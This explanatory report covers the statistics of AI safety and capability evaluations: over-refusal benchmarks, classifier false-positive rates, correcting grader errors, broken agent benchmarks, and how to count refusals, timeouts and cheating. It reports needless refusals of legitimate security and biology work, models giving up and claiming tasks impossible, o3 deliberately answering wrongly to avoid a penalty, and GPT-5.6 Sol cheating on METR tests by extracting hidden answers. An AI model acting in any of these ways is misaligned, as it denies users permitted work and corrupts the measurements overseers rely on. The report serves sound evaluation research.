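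Evaluators test for needless refusals with harmless requests that look harmful, because a model would rarely refuse an ordinary one. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts, including one that asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 that models were especially likely to refuse.

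The test reached that size because language models wrote its prompts and other language models checked that they were harmless. The checking models may share the faults of the models under test. If they misclassify a harmless prompt as harmful, the test loses the kind of request that models tend to refuse needlessly. If they let a harmful prompt through, a model that correctly refuses it gets a worse score.

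A request can also be harmless by one standard and forbidden by another. Fable's safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests for danger, block penetration testing and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Security firms and university biologists do this kind of work legitimately, so when Fable blocks them, the refusal is needless for the user even though the classifier has applied its rule correctly. An evaluator has to decide whether "harmless" means allowed by the developer's policy or harmless in the user's actual work, because the two definitions can give very different rates of over-refusal.

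### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.1%, and one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

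The classifier would look far better in a test where half the requests were harmful.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct flags per ten million requests | Wrong flags per ten million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

The TPR and FPR are the same in every row. For half the flags in the last row to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its value in the table. Developers can get closer to half by sending only the flagged requests to a second classifier. If the second classifier had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 90 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain. The mistakes are probably related, though, because a request that looks dangerous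 to one classifier may well look dangerous to the other.

Whether 10,000 wrong flags are tolerable depends on what a flag does. If each one blocks a user, the classifier interrupts about one harmless request in 1,000, and most of those interruptions may fall on a small group such as biologists. Claude's self-assessment, the monitoring method that Zhang and colleagues described, only marks conversations for later investigation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it finds 78% of all the conversations that the stronger classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones. An FPR of 1% would mean 100,000 wrong flags in ten million harmless conversations. That would be a lot of needless blocking if each flag blocked a user, but reviewers can start with the conversations that Claude marked as most urgent.

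### Test rates and block rates

The share of real traffic that a safeguard blocks is not an FPR. If a share *π* of requests is harmful, then:

block rate = *π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR

The block rate includes correct blocks, and its denominator is all requests rather than only the harmless ones. The mix of harmless requests also differs between tests and real use. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the prompts in a set like XSTest, where every harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. If such prompts make up 1% of harmless traffic and the classifier never flags the rest, its false positive rate in real use is 0.1%.

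Published block rates often use yet another unit, such as the session. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the classifiers to trigger in less than 5% of sessions and conceded that they would catch some harmless prompts. If a session has 20 requests, all harmless, and the classifier independently flags each with a probability of 0.25%, it will trigger in 4.9% of sessions. A rate near 5% per session is therefore compatible with an FPR of 0.25% per request, but also with a lower FPR and some harmful requests.

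Changes in block counts are ambiguous too. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. The decline could mean that the classifiers block fewer harmless requests, that they miss more harmful ones, or that users send fewer risky requests. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust, but the block count can't confirm that. In the invented example with 95 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones, the total would fall by less than 1% if the classifier stopped catching harmful requests altogether. Detecting that loss would require a test on requests known to be harmful.

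## How grader errors distort a failure rate

When a grader wrongly flags a response as harmful, the error raises the published failure rate, whatever definition of harm the grader applies, whereas the same error by a safeguard inconveniences a user.

### Working back to the true rate

A grader's observed rate has the same form as a safeguard's block rate. If θ is the true failure rate, then on average:

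observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first equation for attack success rates. Rogan and Gladen published the second in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a grader flags 90% of real failures (its TPR) and 3% of acceptable responses (its FPR), and it flags 5% of all responses. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. At that rate, 1,000 responses would include about 23 real failures, and the grader would flag about 21 of them. It would also flag about 29 of the 977 acceptable responses, so more than half of its flags would be wrong and the observed rate would be over twice the corrected estimate.

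With failures this rare, the FPR causes most of the distortion. Wrong flags add 2.9 percentage points to the rate, while missed failures subtract only 0.2. The next table keeps the observed rate at 5% and varies the evaluator's assumptions about the grader.

| TPR | FPR | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 2.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.4% |
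| 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0% |

The corrected failure rate barely changes if the estimate of the true positive rate (TPR) is off by ten percentage points, but it changes by about half if the estimate of the false positive rate (FPR) is off by one. If the observed failure rate is lower than the FPR, the corrected rate is negative, and the evaluator can conclude only that the true rate is probably small.

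An FPR of 3% also means that a model that never failed would still score 3%. This makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, the rate measured with this grader falls from 6.5% to 4.7%, a drop of only about a quarter. For very rare failures, even a tiny FPR could account for the entire measured rate. Williams and colleagues' production rate for extremism in GPT‑5.2 was 0.8 per 100,000 responses, and an FPR of 0.0008% would produce that figure even if there were no real failures.

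When failures are common, the grader's missed failures outnumber its false alarms. The two errors cancel when the true failure rate θ equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 23% for this grader. The grader overstates any lower failure rate and understates any higher one.

### Estimating the grader's error rates

In practice nobody knows the TPR and FPR exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out a procedure for estimating them and for carrying the uncertainty into the final interval:

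1. Run the grader on all *n* test responses and record the share *r* that it flags.
2. Have people label a separate calibration set of responses, and run the same grader on those responses too.
3. Estimate the TPR as the share of human-labelled failures that the grader flagged, and the FPR as the share of human-labelled non-failures that it flagged.
4. Put *r* and the two estimates into the correction formula.
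5. Calculate an interval that reflects the limited size of both sets.

Lee and colleagues write their formulas for accuracy. In terms of failures, with *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ non-failures in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

Var(θ) = [ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term inside the brackets comes from the test set, and the other two come from the calibration set. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)², which is less than 1 for an imperfect grader, makes all three terms larger. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the test results. They limit the interval to the range from 0% to 100%.

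If the grader above scored 1,000 test responses, an evaluator who treated it as perfect would publish a failure rate of 5.0%, with an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 2.3%. With a calibration set of 100 failures and 100 non-failures, the corrected interval runs from 0% to 6.4% before the small-sample adjustments. Uncertainty in the FPR accounts for 85% of the corrected estimate's variance, so even unlimited test responses would reduce its standard error only from 2.1 percentage points to 1.9.

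It helps more to spend the human labels differently. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this, which in terms of failures is:

*m*₁/*m*₀ ≈ *r*/(1 − *r*) × √((1 − TPR)/FPR)

Here the rule assigns about 18 of the 200 labels to failures and the rest to non-failures. Even a rough split of 20 to 180 lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to about 1.6. To apply the rule, an evaluator first needs rough error rates, which can come from labeling a small pilot set, for example ten responses of each kind.

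In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few true values where the grader's two errors cancelled out. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The correction also widened the intervals, which averaged between 18 and 27 percentage points from end to end, too wide to separate closely matched models.

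### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator who pays for human labels could skip the grader and calculate the failure rate from the labelled responses alone. Lee and colleagues compared this estimate with one that uses the same labels to correct for the grader's errors. On Chatbot Arena, human labels alone gave the lower variance for all seven graders tested, including Claude Opus 4.6. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the grader, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance.

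When failures are rare, estimating the failure rate directly from human labels tends to be more precise than using those labels to calibrate a grader. At a true rate of 2.3%, people would have to label about 780 randomly chosen responses to find 18 failures, and the failure rate in that sample would have a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points. If the evaluator used the same 780 labels only to calibrate the grader, the standard error would be about 0.72 points, however many responses the grader then marked. For a grader with a TPR of 0.90 to give the better estimate, its FPR would have to be about 1.6% or lower.

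The evaluator doesn't have to choose, though, because some methods use the human labels twice, both as direct evidence about the failure rate and as a check on the grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, brings one of these, prediction-powered inference (PPI), to ordinary statistical tests through a free software library called evalstats. For a failure rate, with each label equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the basic calculation is:

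estimate = grader's rate on all responses + average of (human label − grader's label) on the human-labelled sample

If a grader flags 5.0% of 10,000 responses, its error can be estimated from a random sample of 500 that people also label. If the grader flags 26 of the 500 (5.2%) and people find only 12 failures (2.4%), subtracting the 2.8-point difference from 5.0% gives an estimated failure rate of 2.2%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's labels less weight when they correlate weakly with the human labels, so with enough data the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

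How much the grader adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones:

ρ² = (TPR − FPR)² × θ(1 − θ) / (*r*(1 − *r*))

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using from a ρ² of about 0.4, where it makes each human label about as informative as 1.5 labels, and not worth using below 0.2. The grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.36. With a large pool of graded responses, it would make 780 human labels about as informative as 1,200. On a test where half the responses were failures, the same grader would have a ρ² of 0.76. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader that performed well on a hard test will save as much labelling on a test where failures are rare.

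Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make slightly better use of a small number of labels. They use maximum likelihood to find the values of θ, TPR and FPR that best explain all the human and grader labels together. They also restrict the TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels make plausible, normally 75% credible intervals, because an unrestricted fit can drift to unlikely values when there are few labels.

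The restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, in tests on a set of toxic online comments and on SafeRLHF, a public set of safety-rated answers. Letting the grader's true and false positive rates vary with its confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. These figures correspond to reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error.

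Restricting the TPR and FPR to ranges can bias the estimate if the ranges are wrong. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes both rates at particular values, and find that more data does not remove the bias. An error in the FPR affects the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the TPR, where θ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 2.3%, this is about 42 times as much.

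### Testing a model against a limit

A developer may need to know only whether the failure rate is below some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a hypothesis test that starts from the assumption that the model is *not* good enough. They first convert the limit into the rate that an imperfect grader would report for a model exactly at the limit:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

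For a limit of 5% and the grader above, α′ is 7.35%. The model passes only if its observed rate is far enough below α′ that chance and errors in the estimated TPR and FPR are unlikely to explain the gap.

The size of the calibration set can determine whether a model passes. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 responses and flags 5% of them as failures. With 100 failures and 100 non-failures in the calibration set, the model needs an observed rate below about 4.6% to pass, so it doesn't pass, even though its corrected failure rate is only 2.3%. With 1,000 non-failures instead of 100, the cut-off rises to about 6.4% and the model passes.

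Feng and colleagues tried the test on two sets of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF. The chance of passing a model that should have failed stayed near the intended 5%. The test was better at passing good models than one using human labels alone only when the grader was accurate enough, and tests based on PPI were usually better at this than both. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power because their method shows how the grader errs, which helps the evaluator choose a better one. No practical method matched a hypothetical version of the test in which the evaluator knew the grader's TPR and FPR exactly.

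The paper describes the 5% guarantee as holding for finite samples, but its theorem includes error terms that shrink only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny. Many safety tests are run under these conditions, so developers would need a more exact method for them.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

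Evaluators often defend a grader by reporting its accuracy or its agreement with people. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B.

The reason is that different mixes of errors can give the same accuracy. Solving the equations for this example gives the following rates.

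| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The grader produces more false negatives than false positives on A, and the reverse on B. Correcting with each system's own error rates gives 0.50 for both. Pooling the calibration data would instead give both systems a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, and the corrected rates would be 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The correction would then widen the gap between the systems from 14 points to 23, although their true rates are equal.

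The observed failure rate can be higher or lower than the true rate by up to the share of responses the grader misclassifies. If 2% of responses are failures, a grader with 98% accuracy could produce an observed rate anywhere from 0%, if it flags nothing, to 4%, if it flags every failure and wrongly flags another 2% of responses.

Grader errors vary between systems. Besides the problem with Claude 2.1, Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that observed attack success rates fall as the model under test writes longer replies, perhaps because the grader's errors depend on length. Other researchers found that language models favour their own output when grading. Errors also vary with the method of attack. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense can make a model produce confused replies that common graders mistake for successes, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. Chouldechova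 and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and each jailbreaking method.

A grader that agrees well with people can still distort a comparison. Arawjo reanalysed 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, which trained raters had scored for quality. A panel of six language models also scored the essays. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the raters was a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally describe as "substantial". A standard test on the panel's scores found a highly significant difference in quality between topics (*p* = 0.00019), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The panel had mainly overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. Using the raters' scores for the 30 sampled essays per topic to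 correct the comparison gave *p* = 0.31.

Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of labels. In 3.7% of them, the corrected analysis would have led a researcher to report a difference, the same share as with human labels alone. In simulations of pass/fail grading, biased graders with a kappa of 0.81 still led to a false report of a difference about 37% of the time. These results concern scores and comparisons rather than failure rates, but both are distorted in the same way, because a large sample makes the grader's bias look like a precise finding.

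### Errors in programs that grade

Grading an agent's work with automated tests is more repeatable than asking a language model to judge it, but the tests can still reject correct work or accept bad work. Here a failure counts as a positive, so rejecting correct work raises the false positive rate (FPR), and accepting bad work lowers the true positive rate (TPR). Writers on capability tests often use these terms the other way round because they count successes as positives.

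OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in public software, and found that 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken. In mathematics, a wrong answer key has the same effect as a faulty test, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, has had to correct its FrontierMath benchmark.

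These errors make up a larger share of reported failures as models improve, just as a small FPR can account for most of the reported rate when harmful answers are rare. If a model truly fails 5% of tasks, but faulty tests reject 10% of its correct solutions, the reported failure rate is 14.5%, and about two-thirds of the reported failures are mistakes in the benchmark. The difference between two models near the top of such a benchmark may therefore reflect how often each one happens to satisfy the faulty tests.

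Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected evidence of the opposite error. Earlier research had found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix, because the tests didn't cover important cases. Those errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that incomplete tests in KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

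KernelBench checks each program against a correct one on automatically generated inputs, and poorly chosen inputs can hide errors. For example, ReLU, a function used in neural networks, returns 0 for every negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

Sometimes the check works as designed, but an agent can pass the task without the skill it is meant to test. τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, where the right outcome is to leave the company's database unchanged. An agent that returned nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

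Zhu and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist for benchmark developers, which includes having people verify the test cases and using an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws that could make the grader wrong about whether an agent had succeeded, and seven had flaws that could let an agent succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Developers may have fixed some of these benchmarks since 2025, but scores published before a fix are still in circulation.

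Faulty tests and unreliable language-model graders need different remedies. Running more trials doesn't average out the errors from a faulty test, as with the τ-bench tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out. But a fixed benchmark has a limited number of tests, so experts can inspect and repair all of them once. Repairing or removing a broken task is better than subtracting an average error rate, which would leave the wrong models at the top.

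### The case against correction

One objection to correction is that it needs human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels for each condition and treats 15 as the minimum. That may be enough for essay scores, but at a failure rate of 2.3%, a random sample of 30 responses has about a 50% chance of containing no failures, in which case the evaluator couldn't estimate the TPR. Adding known failures to the calibration set solves this problem, provided they resemble the ones in the test.

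Correction also relies on the human labels being true. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or follow a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Suppose that people find every real failure but also wrongly mark 1% of acceptable responses as failures. In the running example, their labels would put the failure rate at 3.3% instead of 2.3%. The corrected estimate would also be 3.3%, because acceptable responses that people marked as failures but the grader passed would count as missed failures and lower the estimated TPR. The corrected rate therefore estimates the rate that human labellers would have reported, which can differ from the true rate. Their judgement may still be the best available standard for questions such as whether a story is harmful.

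The most serious objection is that a grader's error rates may differ between models. Lee and colleagues' method works even if the shares of failures in the calibration and test sets are very different, whereas basic PPI becomes biased. But their method assumes that the TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. If an evaluator measured an FPR of 3% on an old model, and a new model's style raises it to 5%, a true failure rate of 2.3% appears as 7.0%, and the formula lowers it only to 4.6%. If the new style instead reduces the FPR to 1%, the corrected estimate is almost zero. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, but this helps only if the evaluator has identified the right groups. Otherwise, each new model needs its own calibration labels.

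These objections justify wide intervals and fresh labels, but not publishing the raw rate instead, which relies on the stronger assumption that the grader never errs. If the grader's error rates are the same for two models, their raw rates put them in the right order, but the gap between the raw rates is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The essay example suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume the error rates are the same.

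For rare failures, a simpler remedy is to have people check every response that the grader flags. In the running example, reviewers would read 50 of the 1,000 responses, confirm about 21 failures and discard about 29 wrong flags. This gives a rate of 2.1% and removes nearly all the distortion. The rest comes from failures that the grader missed, which the evaluator can estimate by labelling a random sample of the unflagged responses. If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate among unflagged responses below about 1%.

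## How refusals, crashes, cheating and other unscorable results are counted

Correcting for a grader's errors doesn't help when a trial ends without a valid result to grade. The evaluator still has to decide whether and how to count it, and if a model often refuses, runs out of time or cheats, that decision can change the failure rate more than the grader's mistakes do.

| Result | What happened | What the evaluator doesn't learn |
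|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | A server, network or tool broke | How the model would have done on a working system |
| Timeout or exhausted budget | The trial hit a limit on time, tokens or steps | Whether the model would have finished with more |
| Refusal in a capability test | The model wouldn't attempt the task | Whether it could have done it |
| Cheating | The model passed by a route the task forbids | Whether it could have passed honestly |
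| Grader abstention | The grader gave no verdict | Whether the response was a failure |

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish refusals, crashes or cheating from ordinary results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should read the logs, which record everything an agent saw, wrote and did. They cite benchmarks on which tool-use errors accounted for over half of failed tasks. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would bring a penalty, a motive that evaluators could find only by reading its reasoning.

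### Four treatments

Counting unscorable trials as failures keeps the denominator fixed, so a developer can't improve a score by discarding awkward trials. It also reflects the user's experience, since a user whose agent times out has no finished work, whatever the cause. But this method is cautious only when the evaluation is meant to show that a model is useful. If it is meant to show that a model can't help build a weapon, counting refusals as failures can make the model look safer than it is, because an attacker who gets past the refusals may still find the ability intact.

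Counting unscorable results as successes is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know the most a model could do. A model that cheats by extracting a task's hidden source code has shown some hacking skill, even if it never wrote the program it was asked for. In a jailbreaking test, refusals and responses that break off partway both count as successes for the model's safeguards.

Dropping unscorable results is right when their cause has nothing to do with the model. If a data centre loses power, counting the interrupted trials as failures would penalise whichever model was running. The evaluator can also rerun those trials, if the same rule applies to every model. Rerunning refusals is riskier. A model that refuses four times and completes the task on the fifth attempt has shown that it can do the task, but a report that mentions only the fifth attempt hides an 80% refusal rate.

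Reporting separate counts of passes, failures, refusals, timeouts and cases of cheating preserves the most information, because readers can use them to calculate the failure rate under any of the other ways of counting. But it leaves no single figure for ranking models, and each category needs its own written criterion.

Such criteria are hard to write, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. In their worked example, models did surprisingly badly on hacking exercises, partly because some had refused. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of the refusals, so they had a language model sort whole transcripts into four classes:

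- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to do the task;
- partial refusal, where it objects but makes real progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never tries.

The classifier chose the right class for 99% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. The check also showed that some models gave up early and claimed that the exercise was impossible. Dubois and colleagues widened "indirect refusal" to include this behaviour, which is debatable, because a model that gives up may be unable to do the exercise. An evaluator who then dropped all refusals would also drop some genuine failures. According to the guide, whether to exclude affected logs, fill in estimates for missing values or carry on with incomplete data depends on the purpose of the analysis.

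Graders also abstain for mundane reasons. Dubois and colleagues report that a grading model sometimes replies that it cannot assess a transcript, or starts doing the task itself. Clearer instructions often fix this, and a person can grade any transcripts still left without a grade, so grader abstention is usually the easiest of the five problems to solve.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of treatment mattered enormously in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol before its release. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. According to Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay about the measure, it then fits a logistic curve to the success rates and finds where the curve crosses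 50%. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half), and β describes how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT‑5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT‑5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

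| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, partly because the curve turns moderate changes in success rates into large changes in the horizon. If β were 0.6 in all three cases (an invented value), the three horizons would correspond to success rates of about 45%, 71% and 84% on tasks that take a person 16 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long or longer. The difference between 45% and 84% equals about two of those five tasks.

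Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks. Those tasks were informative because the estimate needs evidence from both sides of the 50% point. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a model's ability with easier tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. Without the long tasks, the curve is fitted mainly to shorter ones, and a horizon of a few days fits the remaining data about as well as one of several months. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

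METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on which cheating METR detected and how it counted it, and METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. The largest estimate was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the smallest could still be too high, because it gives the model no credit for detected cheating but counts undetected cheating as success. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

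Cheating wasn't the only problem with the measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one of these, the model designs an AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it.

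With longer tasks, discarding a few trials is less likely to remove most of the evidence near the 50% point. Human scoring leaves fewer automatic tests to exploit, but it reintroduces disagreements between graders. With either change, evaluators still have to decide how to count a trial in which the model cheated.

### When dropping results biases a rate

Suppose a share *m* of trials is unscorable, the scorable trials fail at a rate *s*, and the unscorable ones would have failed at a rate *q* if they had run properly. The failure rate over all trials is then:

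θ = (1 − *m*) × *s* + *m* × *q*

An evaluator who drops unscorable trials reports *s*, the failure rate among the scorable ones. This differs from the true failure rate, θ, by *m* × (*s* − *q*), where *m* is the share of trials that are unscorable and *q* is the rate at which those trials would have failed. The error is zero if *q* equals *s*, as it would on average if a power cut hit trials at random. If 10% of trials are unscorable and would have failed 60% of the time, and the rest fail 20% of the time, the true rate is 24% and the reported rate is 20%.

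The size of the error therefore depends on both the share of results that can't be scored and whether being unscorable is related to difficulty or to the behaviour under test. Timeouts are usually related to difficulty, because hard tasks take longer. Cheating probably is too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or can't use an easier route. Excluding runs where the model cheated would then mostly remove tasks that it found hard.

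In a safety test, the behaviour being tested can itself make a trial unscorable. For example, a provider's filter might cut the connection whenever an answer becomes dangerous. An evaluator who drops these trials as network errors would remove many of the harmful answers. An evaluator measuring what reaches the user should grade the text that got through before the cut, while one estimating the harm in what the model would have written without the filter should include the cut-off answers in that estimate.

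How to count timeouts also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a token limit that stops an agent too early undermines a test of its general ability to attack networks. If the test is explicitly about one model with one set of tools and one budget, running out of budget is a legitimate failure, but the result may not apply to other setups. Where a bigger budget improves performance, as it did in AISI's cyber tests, a timeout may show only that the budget was too small.

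Evaluators can look for such relations by comparing the unscorable share across models, topics and levels of difficulty. Equal shares are reassuring but don't prove that *q* equals *s*. Following up a random sample of the unscorable trials is a better check. In the example above, an evaluator might rerun 50 timed-out trials with a larger budget and find that 30 fail, which puts *q* at about 60%. This estimates what the model would do with enough time, but those trials still failed under the original budget.

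### Upper and lower bounds

If no follow-up is possible, the evaluator can calculate the rate twice, counting every unscorable result first as a pass and then as a failure. With *f* failures and *u* unscorable results in *n* trials, the bounds are:

*f*/*n* ≤ failure rate ≤ (*f* + *u*)/*n*

The distance between the two bounds is *u*/*n*, the unscorable share. The rate after dropping unscorable results, *f*/(*n* − *u*), always lies between the bounds, but it is no more trustworthy than other values in that range unless there is reason to think that *q* is close to *s*. In the invented test of 200 harmful requests, the bounds are 3.0% and 5.0%. These bounds don't account for sampling error, so a cautious interval runs from the bottom of the interval around the lower bound to the top of the interval around the upper one.

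In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025), OpenAI reported SWE-bench results on 477 of the benchmark's 500 verified problems, the ones it had validated on its own infrastructure. In *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, published the same month, it explained that solutions to 23 problems could not run there and that counting those problems as zero would lower GPT‑4.1's score from 54.6% to 52.1%. The table converts the published scores to failure rates and adds the bounds.

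| Model | 23 problems dropped, as published | Counted as passes | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| o4-mini | 31.9% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT‑4.1 | 45.4% | 43.3% | 47.9% |

On all 500 problems, o3 could be anywhere from 5.6 percentage points ahead of o4-mini to 3.6 points behind, depending on how each would have done on the missing 23. That range is the worst case, and dropping the problems is defensible here. OpenAI's computers couldn't run solutions to those 23 whichever model wrote them, so every model was scored on the same 477 and the comparison is fair, though it applies only to those problems. Comparisons with other developers' models are less secure because the problem sets can differ. In February 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 489 problems that worked on its own infrastructure.

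Bounds become wide when many trials are unscorable. METR's first and third estimates are bounds of this kind, though only with respect to detected cheating, and a range from 11.3 to over 270 hours is little help to someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. Still, the range is wide because evidence is missing, and publishing only a figure in the middle would hide that.

### Refusals in tests of hacking and sabotage

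Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI analysed 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of its messages were variants of a refusal, which it usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

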